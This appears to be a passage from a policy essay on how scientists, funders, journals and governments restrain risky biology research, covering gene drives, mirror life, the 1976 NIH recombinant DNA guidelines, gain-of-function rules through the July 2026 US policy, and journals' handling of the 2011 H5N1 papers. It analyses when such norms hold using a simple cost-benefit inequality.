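When Roberts and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2024, nobody had released a gene drive organism, but some projects were nearly ready for field trials. The wait has since become a burden for developers. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) belong to a University of California team that hopes to hold a trial in São Tomé and Príncipe. In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, they complain of a "bewildering array" of guidelines and of endless meetings, and they think critics confuse a small trial on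 an island with deployment across a continent. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so they regard delay as a danger in itself. This serious argument gives people an honourable reason to want a norm relaxed.

Yet Lanzaro and Kormos ask national regulators for permission and do not propose to go ahead without it, so the lack of a release is little evidence of self-restraint. The same is true in Burkina Faso, where the Target Malaria project was preparing for an eventual trial. In August 2025 the project released modified mosquitoes there that carried no gene drive, and later that month the government ordered it to suspend its work.

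Among the gene drive norms, developers have been strongly tempted to break only the restraint on field release, which also requires a government's approval. The laboratory safeguards have held for a decade, but few people had much reason to break them because good substitutes were available.

### Mirror life

Scientists have tried to set a limit even earlier for mirror life, which means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Many biological molecules, like hands, differ from their mirror images, and living things overwhelmingly use one form, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. Chemists can already make mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

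The worry is mostly about mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and so might the viruses and protists that kill ordinary bacteria. It would not necessarily starve, since some nutrients have no handedness. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) notes that scientists raised such dangers as early as 1992. Funders paid for the work anyway. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells.

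In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They asked funders not to support mirror life research and scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists' *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research*. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life and gave up that research, which makes their warning more credible than a promise from people who had never wanted to do it.

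Few others had much to lose from a limit on mirror bacteria. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) knew of nobody still trying to make them, and thought that doing so would probably take more than ten years, though $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that. They added that the clearest use for the bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules for drugs, which chemists can already synthesise directly.

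Several American funders have since confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. At the Spirit of Asilomar conference in 2025, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Kevin Esvelt, who led the gene drive warning, contributed to the conference's statements (MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*). UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But as of February 2026, no major scientific body had declared one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed.

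### Where to stop

Scientists agree much less about the steps towards a mirror cell. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the machine that builds a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins in a test tube far more easily than chemists can. It would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if researchers never put it into a cell.

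Ting Zhu, a chemist who has built parts of the mirror machinery, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to halting research on mirror molecules. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post, summarises the case. Zhu argues that a mirror organism is well beyond present science, and that a mirror ribosome would probably greatly speed up drug discovery. On this view, a ban now would be like banning molecular cloning before it had produced insulin.

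The comparison with cloning is weaker than it looks, because biologists did halt part of that work in 1974 and bacteria were still making human insulin four years later. Zhu has a stronger argument against drawing the line too early in the chain of research, since mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs. Cuéllar and colleagues think rules can spare such work but admit that nobody has settled where the line should go. They also warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would make mirror bacteria easier to create.

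Other critics doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated it and neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs available. Computer simulations that Fady co-wrote suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain that the bacteria could evade the immune system, and Fady wants laboratories to test this without making anything alive.

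In July 2026 the norm gained some legal force in the United States. The United States Government (2026) bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, and according to a footnote this "includes creation of mirror organisms". The footnote does not mention ribosomes, but the ban also covers work with a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, so reviewers may have to decide whether work on a mirror ribosome carries that risk.

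### Strength or low cost

Downs and colleagues judge a rule by how far it changes what people would have done anyway. Early agreements look weak by that standard. Most signatories of the gene drive safeguards gave up little, and most biologists who oppose mirror life had never planned to make it.

Scientists may give up little by following a limit at first but much more later. Suppose that cheating carries an expected loss of 4, and that its benefit starts at 1 but grows by 50% each year as laboratories hire people and win grants. The benefit passes 4 in the fourth year, and the norm fails even though nobody's principles have changed. Gene drive research has followed a similar path. The 2015 safeguards let laboratory work continue, and that work led to teams, donors and health officials who now want a release.

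A halt on the whole line of work can stop that growth. If no laboratory hires people to build mirror cells, nobody's job will depend on building them, and the benefit may stay near 1. That would be a strength, although it would come from when the scientists agreed rather than how firmly they believe in the rule. This probably helps explain why scientists agree most widely about the mirror cell, which nobody is known to be building, and disagree about the ribosome, which some laboratories want.

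The drawback of acting early is that people know least about a technology when it is easiest to control, a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The Asilomar statement on mirror life deals with this sensibly by naming the kind of evidence that would justify lifting the restraint. Researchers can gather some of that evidence without coming close to building a mirror cell.

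Scientists urged restraint on germline editing in 2015, before any clinic depended on edited embryos, but early timing was not enough. Many couples who feared passing on a disease could have their embryos screened instead. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and clinics could already help such couples have uninfected children by washing the sperm. These alternatives helped the parents but not He, because washing sperm would not have made him the first person to edit a baby. A geneticist who uses a split drive, by contrast, still gets a result to publish.

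## Funders who attach conditions to money

Even when scientists stand to gain a lot from breaking a norm, as He Jiankui did, a funder can deter them by raising L, the loss in the compliance inequality. It can make following the norm a condition of its grants, so that a grantee who breaks it may lose the money. This requires no new law, because funders already choose what they pay for.

This adds more to L when a laboratory gets more of its money from that funder. In the earlier example, a norm failed because p was 0.2, L was 10 and B was 4, so the expected loss was only 2. Suppose a funder now threatens a five-year ban on grants, and a laboratory gets 4 a year from it. L rises to 30 and the expected loss to 6, so the norm holds. For a laboratory that gets only 1 a year from the funder, L is 15 and the expected loss is 3, which is still less than B. A company that takes no grants still faces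 an expected loss of 2.

### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The organisers of Asilomar had asked NIH for a standing committee on recombinant DNA, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met immediately after the conference. Singer wrote in 1976 that it had worked intensively for a year and a half. Donald Fredrickson, who had since become NIH's director, released the committee's Guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to NIH (1976), they governed NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors from that day, but NIH only expected other laboratories to adopt them.

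The Guidelines prohibited five kinds of experiment outright:

- cloning DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and tumour viruses
- deliberately making recombinant DNA that contains genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- using recombinant DNA to make a plant disease more virulent or able to attack new hosts
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
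- giving a microbe a drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally, if this could spoil a treatment

Researchers also needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make something harmful. Everything else could go ahead under a combination of physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
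|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted access, warning signs, and safety cabinets for work that throws up a lot of spray |
| P3 | Double doors or an airlock, air that flows inwards, and safety cabinets for all open work |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed area, airlocks, closed glove cabinets, and a shower on the way out |

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does poorly in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the cloned DNA alive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people. DNA from species closer to humans required a stricter combination of physical and biological containment, since their cells were more likely to carry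 viruses that infect us. Random fragments of mouse DNA required P3 with EK2, while those from adult monkey tissue required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

Physical and biological containment had to work together. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so even an EK2 strain could leave 10,000 survivors if someone poured the litre down a drain.

These terms were stricter than those the scientists had agreed among themselves at Asilomar, according to a summary of the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. NIH began relaxing them in 1979, as no evidence of harm appeared, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

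When an arrangement like this stops being self-governance is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable test is whether the scientists can still change the rule. In 1976 they largely could, because they had asked for the committee and filled most of its seats. In late 1978, after prodding from the health secretary, Fredrickson added more members from outside science to the committee. In 1980 and 1981, some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but NIH relaxed them further and kept them mandatory. By then the people who had asked for the Guidelines could no longer end them, so by this test self-governance had stopped, even though scientists still did much of the reviewing.

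### Why the arrangement worked

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy. He thinks the arrangement worked partly because the federal government, chiefly NIH and the National Science Foundation, dominated funding, and researchers did not want to risk their grants. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how an interagency committee persuaded its member agencies to require compliance from everyone they funded, which closed most of the gap in requirements between federal funders.

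NIH used its power over funding against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, using recombinant DNA without authorisation. An NIH committee found that he had broken both the Guidelines and federal rules on human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. NIH had no authority over hospitals in Israel or Italy, but it could penalise Cline because he depended on it for money at home.

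Walters also credits the committee's open meetings, its broader membership after 1978 and Fredrickson's support, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. Many researchers also believed in the rules, at least at first. The funding explanation is more convincing for the later years, when even Singer complained that NIH was relaxing the Guidelines too slowly. Funding gave researchers a reason to follow even the rules they thought pointless.

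Such rules can also slow research, because a funder can keep them in force after the people bound by them no longer see the need. Walters, a sympathetic witness, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the field by two or three years at most, but he does not show how he reached that figure. He attributes part of the delay to a drafting mistake. The 1976 Guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, so proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it.

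### Companies

A company that used only its own money could ignore funders' conditions. This gap mattered little at first, but it grew quickly once firms such as Genentech wanted to make insulin and other proteins in large tanks.

NIH tried to fill the gap with a voluntary scheme. Companies could submit their projects to the advisory committee, which reviewed them and worked out safety standards for large-scale production. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted projects. NIH also had one indirect hold over firms, since it asked universities to include the containment standards in their licences for inventions made with its grants.

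The committee now had to decide whether to discuss trade secrets in private, although openness had been one of its strengths. Firms that stayed away faced no penalty from NIH. Others took part because a favourable review reassured neighbours and investors, and because their drugs would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration anyway. Fredrickson regarded the committee's role as a stopgap until that agency and others could take over, and he was pleased that it had helped firms to avoid delays in starting production. The scheme therefore shows that companies will submit to review when it helps them, but it provides little evidence of whether they would have given up a profitable product.

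Funding for health research has since shifted towards industry. According to figures in Fredrickson's memoir, the federal government spent $6.8 billion in 1986 and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 the government spent $13.4 billion and industry $18.6 billion, so the federal share of their combined spending had fallen from 52 to 42 percent.

### The funding pause of 2014

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The halt applied to research that makes these viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*.

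Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two disputed H5N1 projects and had helped announce the 2012 pause, complied at once with the funding halt. MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reported that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the funding halt had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for 10 of them.

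Flu researchers had ended their own pause after a year, but they could not end this one. It lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. Before NIH could fund a project likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a panel from across the department had to weigh the project's risks and benefits and advise whether to fund it.

The framework covered pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Covid showed a weakness in that definition, because it kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. In 2022, NIH's biosecurity advisers drafted a proposal to also review work on pathogens like Covid's (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

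### Which money counts

That October, a team at Boston University described a hybrid coronavirus that joined the spike protein of the Omicron variant to the original strain. It killed 80 percent of the infected mice, while the original killed all of them. The public argument was partly about danger, but the university's dispute with NIH was over whether federal money had funded the study. University officials said the study fell outside the federal rules because the government had not funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The team's paper had acknowledged NIH grants, but the university said these had supported the tools and not the experiment.

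A rule tied to particular grants invites disputes over whether it covers an experiment, because a laboratory may pay for the mice from one source and for the freezers and salaries from another. Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that the government investigates only after such an experiment makes headlines, and does so every few years without learning from the last time. They partly blamed institutions' lack of a standard procedure for internal biosafety review.

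NIH already had a better design for recombinant DNA. Its Guidelines are a "term and condition of award" that applies to supported institutions (NIH, 2026), so a university with NIH support must follow them even in an experiment it pays for itself. NIH wants to keep that feature in a replacement policy, which it proposed in August 2026. The policy would cover all biohazards, including unmodified human pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set a deadline of 19 October for replies.

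### A policy that expired before it began

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the review of gain-of-function research with the rules for other research that could be misused. The policy covered more experiments than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for tighter rules for more than a decade, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would not see details of the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Other supporters asked Congress to extend the policy to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funded it, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

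The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, after institutions had prepared to comply, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

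NIH acted quickly to restrict "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and on 7 May it stopped accepting applications for such work. In a notice of 18 June (NIH, 2025), it ended support for this research in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended support for the rest. Grantees had until 30 June to identify any further projects that met the definition, which the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* counted as 13 days.

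By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), a health charity, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Twelve of these fell under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. The charity objected that the researchers were using routine methods to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics. The wording is open to this objection, because growing a resistant strain to find the responsible gene literally confers resistance. A clause written for dangerous work can therefore cover routine work too.

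Officials and scientists also disagreed about who should apply the definition. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had listed projects that might qualify and then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, directed them to submit the full list. NIH defended this in a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, arguing that the staff should not have made that assessment and that the order required a pause on everything that might qualify. Even if NIH read the order correctly, very little remained of the self-governance of 1976, when a committee of scientists had decided what precautions each experiment needed, because an official could now overrule specialists on what counted as dangerous.

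### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The United States Government dated it 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bars federal money for research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also do serious harm to society:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
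2. disrupting a useful immune response or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist drugs or other countermeasures, or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

Researchers make the first judgement and must attest to it in writing. If a project could lead to one of these outcomes, a review entity at the institution assesses it, and a single independent body for the whole government then advises the funding agency. This body makes sure that the project is not of the forbidden kind. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and should normally report within 90 days. Separate provisions restrict research abroad.

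A researcher could avoid all this by attesting that the work carries no such potential. The review body may therefore audit up to 25 percent of these negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audited the full 25 percent and every audit uncovered the truth, p would be 0.25 for a single false attestation, so L would have to exceed four times B to deter it. At that rate, someone who filed one a year for four years would have a 68 percent chance of being audited at least once. Both probabilities are upper limits, because the body may audit fewer attestations and an audit can miss a false one, although the funding agencies also check attestations.

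An offender and their institution can both lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. Grant terms must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This lets the government enforce the condition through the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to combat fraud by contractors. Under the Act, the government can recover three times its losses.

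But the policy's first footnote states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take further "statutory action". Institutions with federal life sciences funding must look for any such work they do with non-federal money and report it every year. A university in the same position as Boston University in 2022 would therefore have to assess its experiment, and report it if it met the definition, but could still pay for it from its own funds. Organisations with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. They are warned that refusal may count against them if they later apply for federal funding, but a private company that never intends to apply can ignore this.

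### Too vague or overdue

Supporters of a ban had waited a long time. In September, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that the deadlines for new restrictions had passed while NIH apparently went on funding risky virus research. When the president signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya had argued that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one through an accident. If he is right, each year of delay adds risk for no benefit.

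Many microbiologists reject the first half of that argument. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy does exempt the development of essential medical products, but researchers often cannot know which basic study will lead to one.

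Both camps complain that the policy is vague. Lipsitch thought it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The policy's wording supports his view. A project goes to review if it has a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed outcome and is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of the same outcome, but the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It also allows the five-year penalty for failing to recognise and report forbidden research that arises unexpectedly, so an honest mistake can bring the same penalty as a lie. Cautious researchers will avoid work that might be forbidden, and some permitted work will stop.

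The wording is broad because earlier rules relied partly on lists of dangerous pathogens, which can miss new ones. Definitions based on outcomes cover more of the research that needs oversight, but also more that doesn't, which leaves much to be settled by the guidance agencies write for their own grantees.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised that guidance within 120 days of the policy, by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed it as pending, and NIH does not appear to have issued it by early December. The policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so agencies could argue they have until mid-January 2027. The projects NIH identified in 2025 as potentially dangerous remain paused until it sets its requirements.

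## Journals as gatekeepers

A funder's threat means little to a researcher who does not need its money, but almost every academic who wants credit for a discovery has to publish it. Journals can therefore enforce a restraint norm by refusing papers on forbidden work, which reduces the credit the work earns its author and so lowers B in the compliance inequality. In the earlier failing example, the benefit of cheating was twice the expected loss, so journals could restore compliance by making the paper worth less than half as much to its author. Refusal by the famous journals alone might be enough.

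Editors may refuse a paper because they object to how the researchers got the result, for instance by experimenting on patients without consent. This can deter other researchers if they expect the refusal before they start. Editors may also fear that a reader will misuse the details, even when they have no complaint about the researchers. Cutting the details may keep a terrorist from getting them, but it hardly lowers B if the main finding still appears under the researchers' names.

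### The editors' statement of 2003

In 2002 *Science* published a paper by American scientists who had made live polio virus from synthetic genetic material. Less than a year earlier, someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and one congressman accused the journal of publishing a blueprint for terrorists. The following January, editors of *Nature*, *Science* and other journals met in Washington with scientists and government officials. In *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, the Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003) agreed that an editor may sometimes conclude that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, and that "the paper should be modified, or not be published" in that case.

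The 32 signatories admitted that they could not yet define such information, and they left each journal to work out its own procedure. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as an attempt to head off heavy-handed regulation.

Few journals seem to have a written policy on "dual-use" research, which people could use for good or harm. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, about 12 had such a policy, and about 9 had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term.

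Nobody appears to have counted the papers that journals have refused on security grounds. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* concludes that editors "almost always opted for full publication", usually after asking for more detail about safety. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several cases in which an editor persuaded authors to remove or change details. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, the best-known disputes all ended in publication, including those over the rebuilt 1918 flu virus and a synthetic horsepox virus. In 2005 the American health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, with an editorial arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer.

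This record probably understates refusals, because nobody else would know if an editor quietly turned a paper down and its authors gave up. But such cases would have to be fairly common to change the overall pattern, which seems unlikely because so few journals had reviewed a dual-use paper.

### Two papers on bird flu

The hardest test of the 2003 statement began in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had a similar result with a less virulent virus. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

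The American government, which had funded both studies through NIH, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The NSABB is an independent committee whose members have security clearance. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The members later called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

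The US government's advice that journals omit details of two H5N1 studies was not binding. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. *Science* made its response conditional on a written government plan to give the omitted details to every responsible scientist who asked for them.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on transmission experiments and on work with strains that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News reported that the board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Board members had discussed a moratorium on communicating such results, but the researchers offered to stop experiments. Both studies were already finished, so the pause could not settle what to do with the papers.

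In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, some of them directly involved in the work, to read the full and cut versions of the papers under tight security. They concluded that cutting the papers was not workable, because nobody had a system for deciding who should see the missing details or for keeping them confidential once laboratories around the world had them. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication after a safety review and more explanation to the public. It also asked the researchers to extend their pause until the authorities had set safety conditions for the work.

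The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not soon help anyone make a virus that was both deadly and easily spread. They expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous mutations, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from it.

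One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp more bluntly that the board had found no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take on the job. By his account, the board changed its mind partly because its first recommendation was impractical, which is a poor reason to think the details were safe.

### An export licence for a manuscript

By then the Dutch government had stepped in. European Union rules require an export licence to send certain technical information about dangerous pathogens out of the Union, with an exception for basic research. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, a licence seemed to be the only instrument available. Fouchier first planned to publish without one, although he risked up to six years in prison (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He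 then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, reasoning that Erasmus had received its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the paper counted as basic research. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, said in an interview for *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) that most people still believed a licence was necessary.

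In *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, Enemark (2017) objects that the Dutch government could only censor the paper or allow it in full. He proposes a third choice, a permit to send findings to selected recipients. Some AI developers have since tried a related approach by releasing models in stages. Enemark concedes that selective sharing would probably help a scientist's career less than publication would. That would be an advantage for a norm that depends on lowering B. But his proposal needs someone to choose the recipients and keep the details confidential, and no agency would accept that job in 2012.

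### What the pause changed

The pause gave governments and WHO time to write rules. In March 2012 the White House issued a policy on dual-use research, and WHO later published guidelines for H5N1 transmission studies. Canada decided to allow the work only in laboratories with the highest level of containment. When the pause ended, CIDRAP News reported that a *Nature* editorial also credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of safety measures.

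The same editorial called the lack of an independent assessment of the risks and benefits regrettable. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers microbiologist who thought the experiments should never have happened, called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible". He complained that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, supported the research but wanted a way to limit who could see the details.

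There is little sign that the pause changed what the researchers wanted to do. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, and to look for mutations that would make other H5N1 strains airborne. Kawaoka had to wait for American funding guidelines. So the pause delayed further experiments by about a year, and after that the funder held them back.

The dispute did not deter similar work either. Both teams had published in two of the world's most famous journals while their own pause was still in force. Punishing them would have been unfair because they had broken no rule. NIH had approved the projects, and the board found that both laboratories had worked under rigorous safety conditions. The case therefore tests only whether journals can withhold details, and provides little evidence about whether they can discourage forbidden research.

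### The embryo paper of 2015

A paper on human embryos comes closer to testing that. Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou used CRISPR to try to repair a gene that causes an inherited blood disorder. The team used embryos that could not develop into babies because two sperm had fertilised each egg. They injected 86 embryos and tested 54 of the survivors. CRISPR had cut the gene in 28, but only 4 of those contained the intended replacement. They also found many unintended mutations elsewhere in the genome.

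Huang said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), partly on ethical grounds. Both journals declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos*, so this account rests on his word. The paper's publication record shows that the Beijing journal *Protein & Cell* received it on 30 March 2015 and accepted it on 1 April. It appeared online on 18 April.

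Two days is very fast for peer review. The journal's publisher explained that the authors had shared the reviewers' comments from *Nature* and *Science* and had already revised the paper to address them (Gizmodo's *Journal Defends Its Publication Of Controversial Human Embryo Study*). The two rejections had therefore helped the paper through its next review. They also did little to limit attention to the paper, which news media around the world covered.

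If the rejections were partly ethical, it is unclear which norm the journals were enforcing. Huang's team had not broken the norm against starting a pregnancy. Journals can hardly enforce a norm that the field has not agreed on, and there was no agreement about the laboratory research itself. Some scientists, including Edward Lanphier, the head of an American gene-editing company, wanted to halt it. Others, such as the bioethicist John Harris, saw nothing wrong with it, because fertility clinics regularly discard embryos like those the team used (Scientific American's *Human Embryo Editing Sparks Epic Ethical Debate*).

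There was also a good argument for publishing. Huang's results were some of the best evidence that the method was not ready for use in patients, and George Daley, a stem-cell biologist at Harvard, called them a stern warning to anyone who thought otherwise. A journal that refuses such a paper may suppress facts that support restraint. The editorial *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology* (Zhang, 2015) similarly defended *Protein & Cell*'s decision to publish as an alarm, not an endorsement. It also urged researchers to avoid ethically risky studies until there were agreed rules, advice that was hard to reconcile with the worldwide attention the paper had just brought its authors.

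### Too late, and easy to avoid

Journals can refuse a paper only after the experiment has been done. He Jiankui's gene-edited twins had already been born when he sent journals his account of them. Defenders of refusal usually reply that it still deters the next researcher, but this requires journals to announce in advance what they will refuse, and few had done so by 2012.

The number of journals also makes gatekeeping difficult. If each journal would refuse a certain paper with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row refuse it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so an author who keeps submitting will probably succeed. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most permissive editor decides for everyone. Still, the tenth journal on an author's list usually brings much less credit than the first, and in the running example that could restore compliance. This loss of credit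 works as a deterrent for routine papers, but a scientific first attracts attention wherever it appears.

Preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review, further weaken journals' control because they give them a dated public claim to a discovery without an editor's consent. The editors of 2003 had already noted that scientists also communicate through meetings and "electronic posting". Boston University's hybrid coronavirus caused an outcry in 2022, when the paper describing it was a preprint. The main server for biology preprints, bioRxiv, screens submissions for biosecurity risks, but authors can instead post a paper on their own website, where other people can copy it within minutes.

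These problems are all reasons to review research earlier. In 2012 the board argued for identifying dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready for print. The White House policy of that March required agencies to check the research they funded for work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the 2014 funding pause took this approach further. Early screening need not be burdensome. Holtcamp describes a review of 3,444 progress reports to NIH that flagged only about 100 (2.9 percent) as possibly dual-use.

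The bird flu case also shows the risk of relying on early review. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code, used the code when he began the project, and followed the safety rules. NIH had agreed to fund a study of whether H5N1 could become airborne. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that the team was still surprised when it succeeded. He and his colleagues at the Dutch academy of sciences wanted a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project, because results and political circumstances can change after the grant. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

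## The threat of legislation

A government can influence research without passing a law. If scientists believe the government will impose rules they like less unless they police themselves, they have a reason to follow their own norms and to make their colleagues follow them too.

Economists have studied how firms respond to the threat of legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because campaigning for a law takes the public time and money, firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough to make it not worthwhile. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that firms reduced their toxic releases as membership increased.

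A credible threat needs a body with the power to make the rule, a majority willing to use that power, and usually some visible event that prompts it to act. Even then, people will restrain themselves only if doing so makes the law less likely. Suppose a law would cost each laboratory H, and its chance is a if the field fails to restrain itself and b if it succeeds. Restraint is then worth

(a − b) × H

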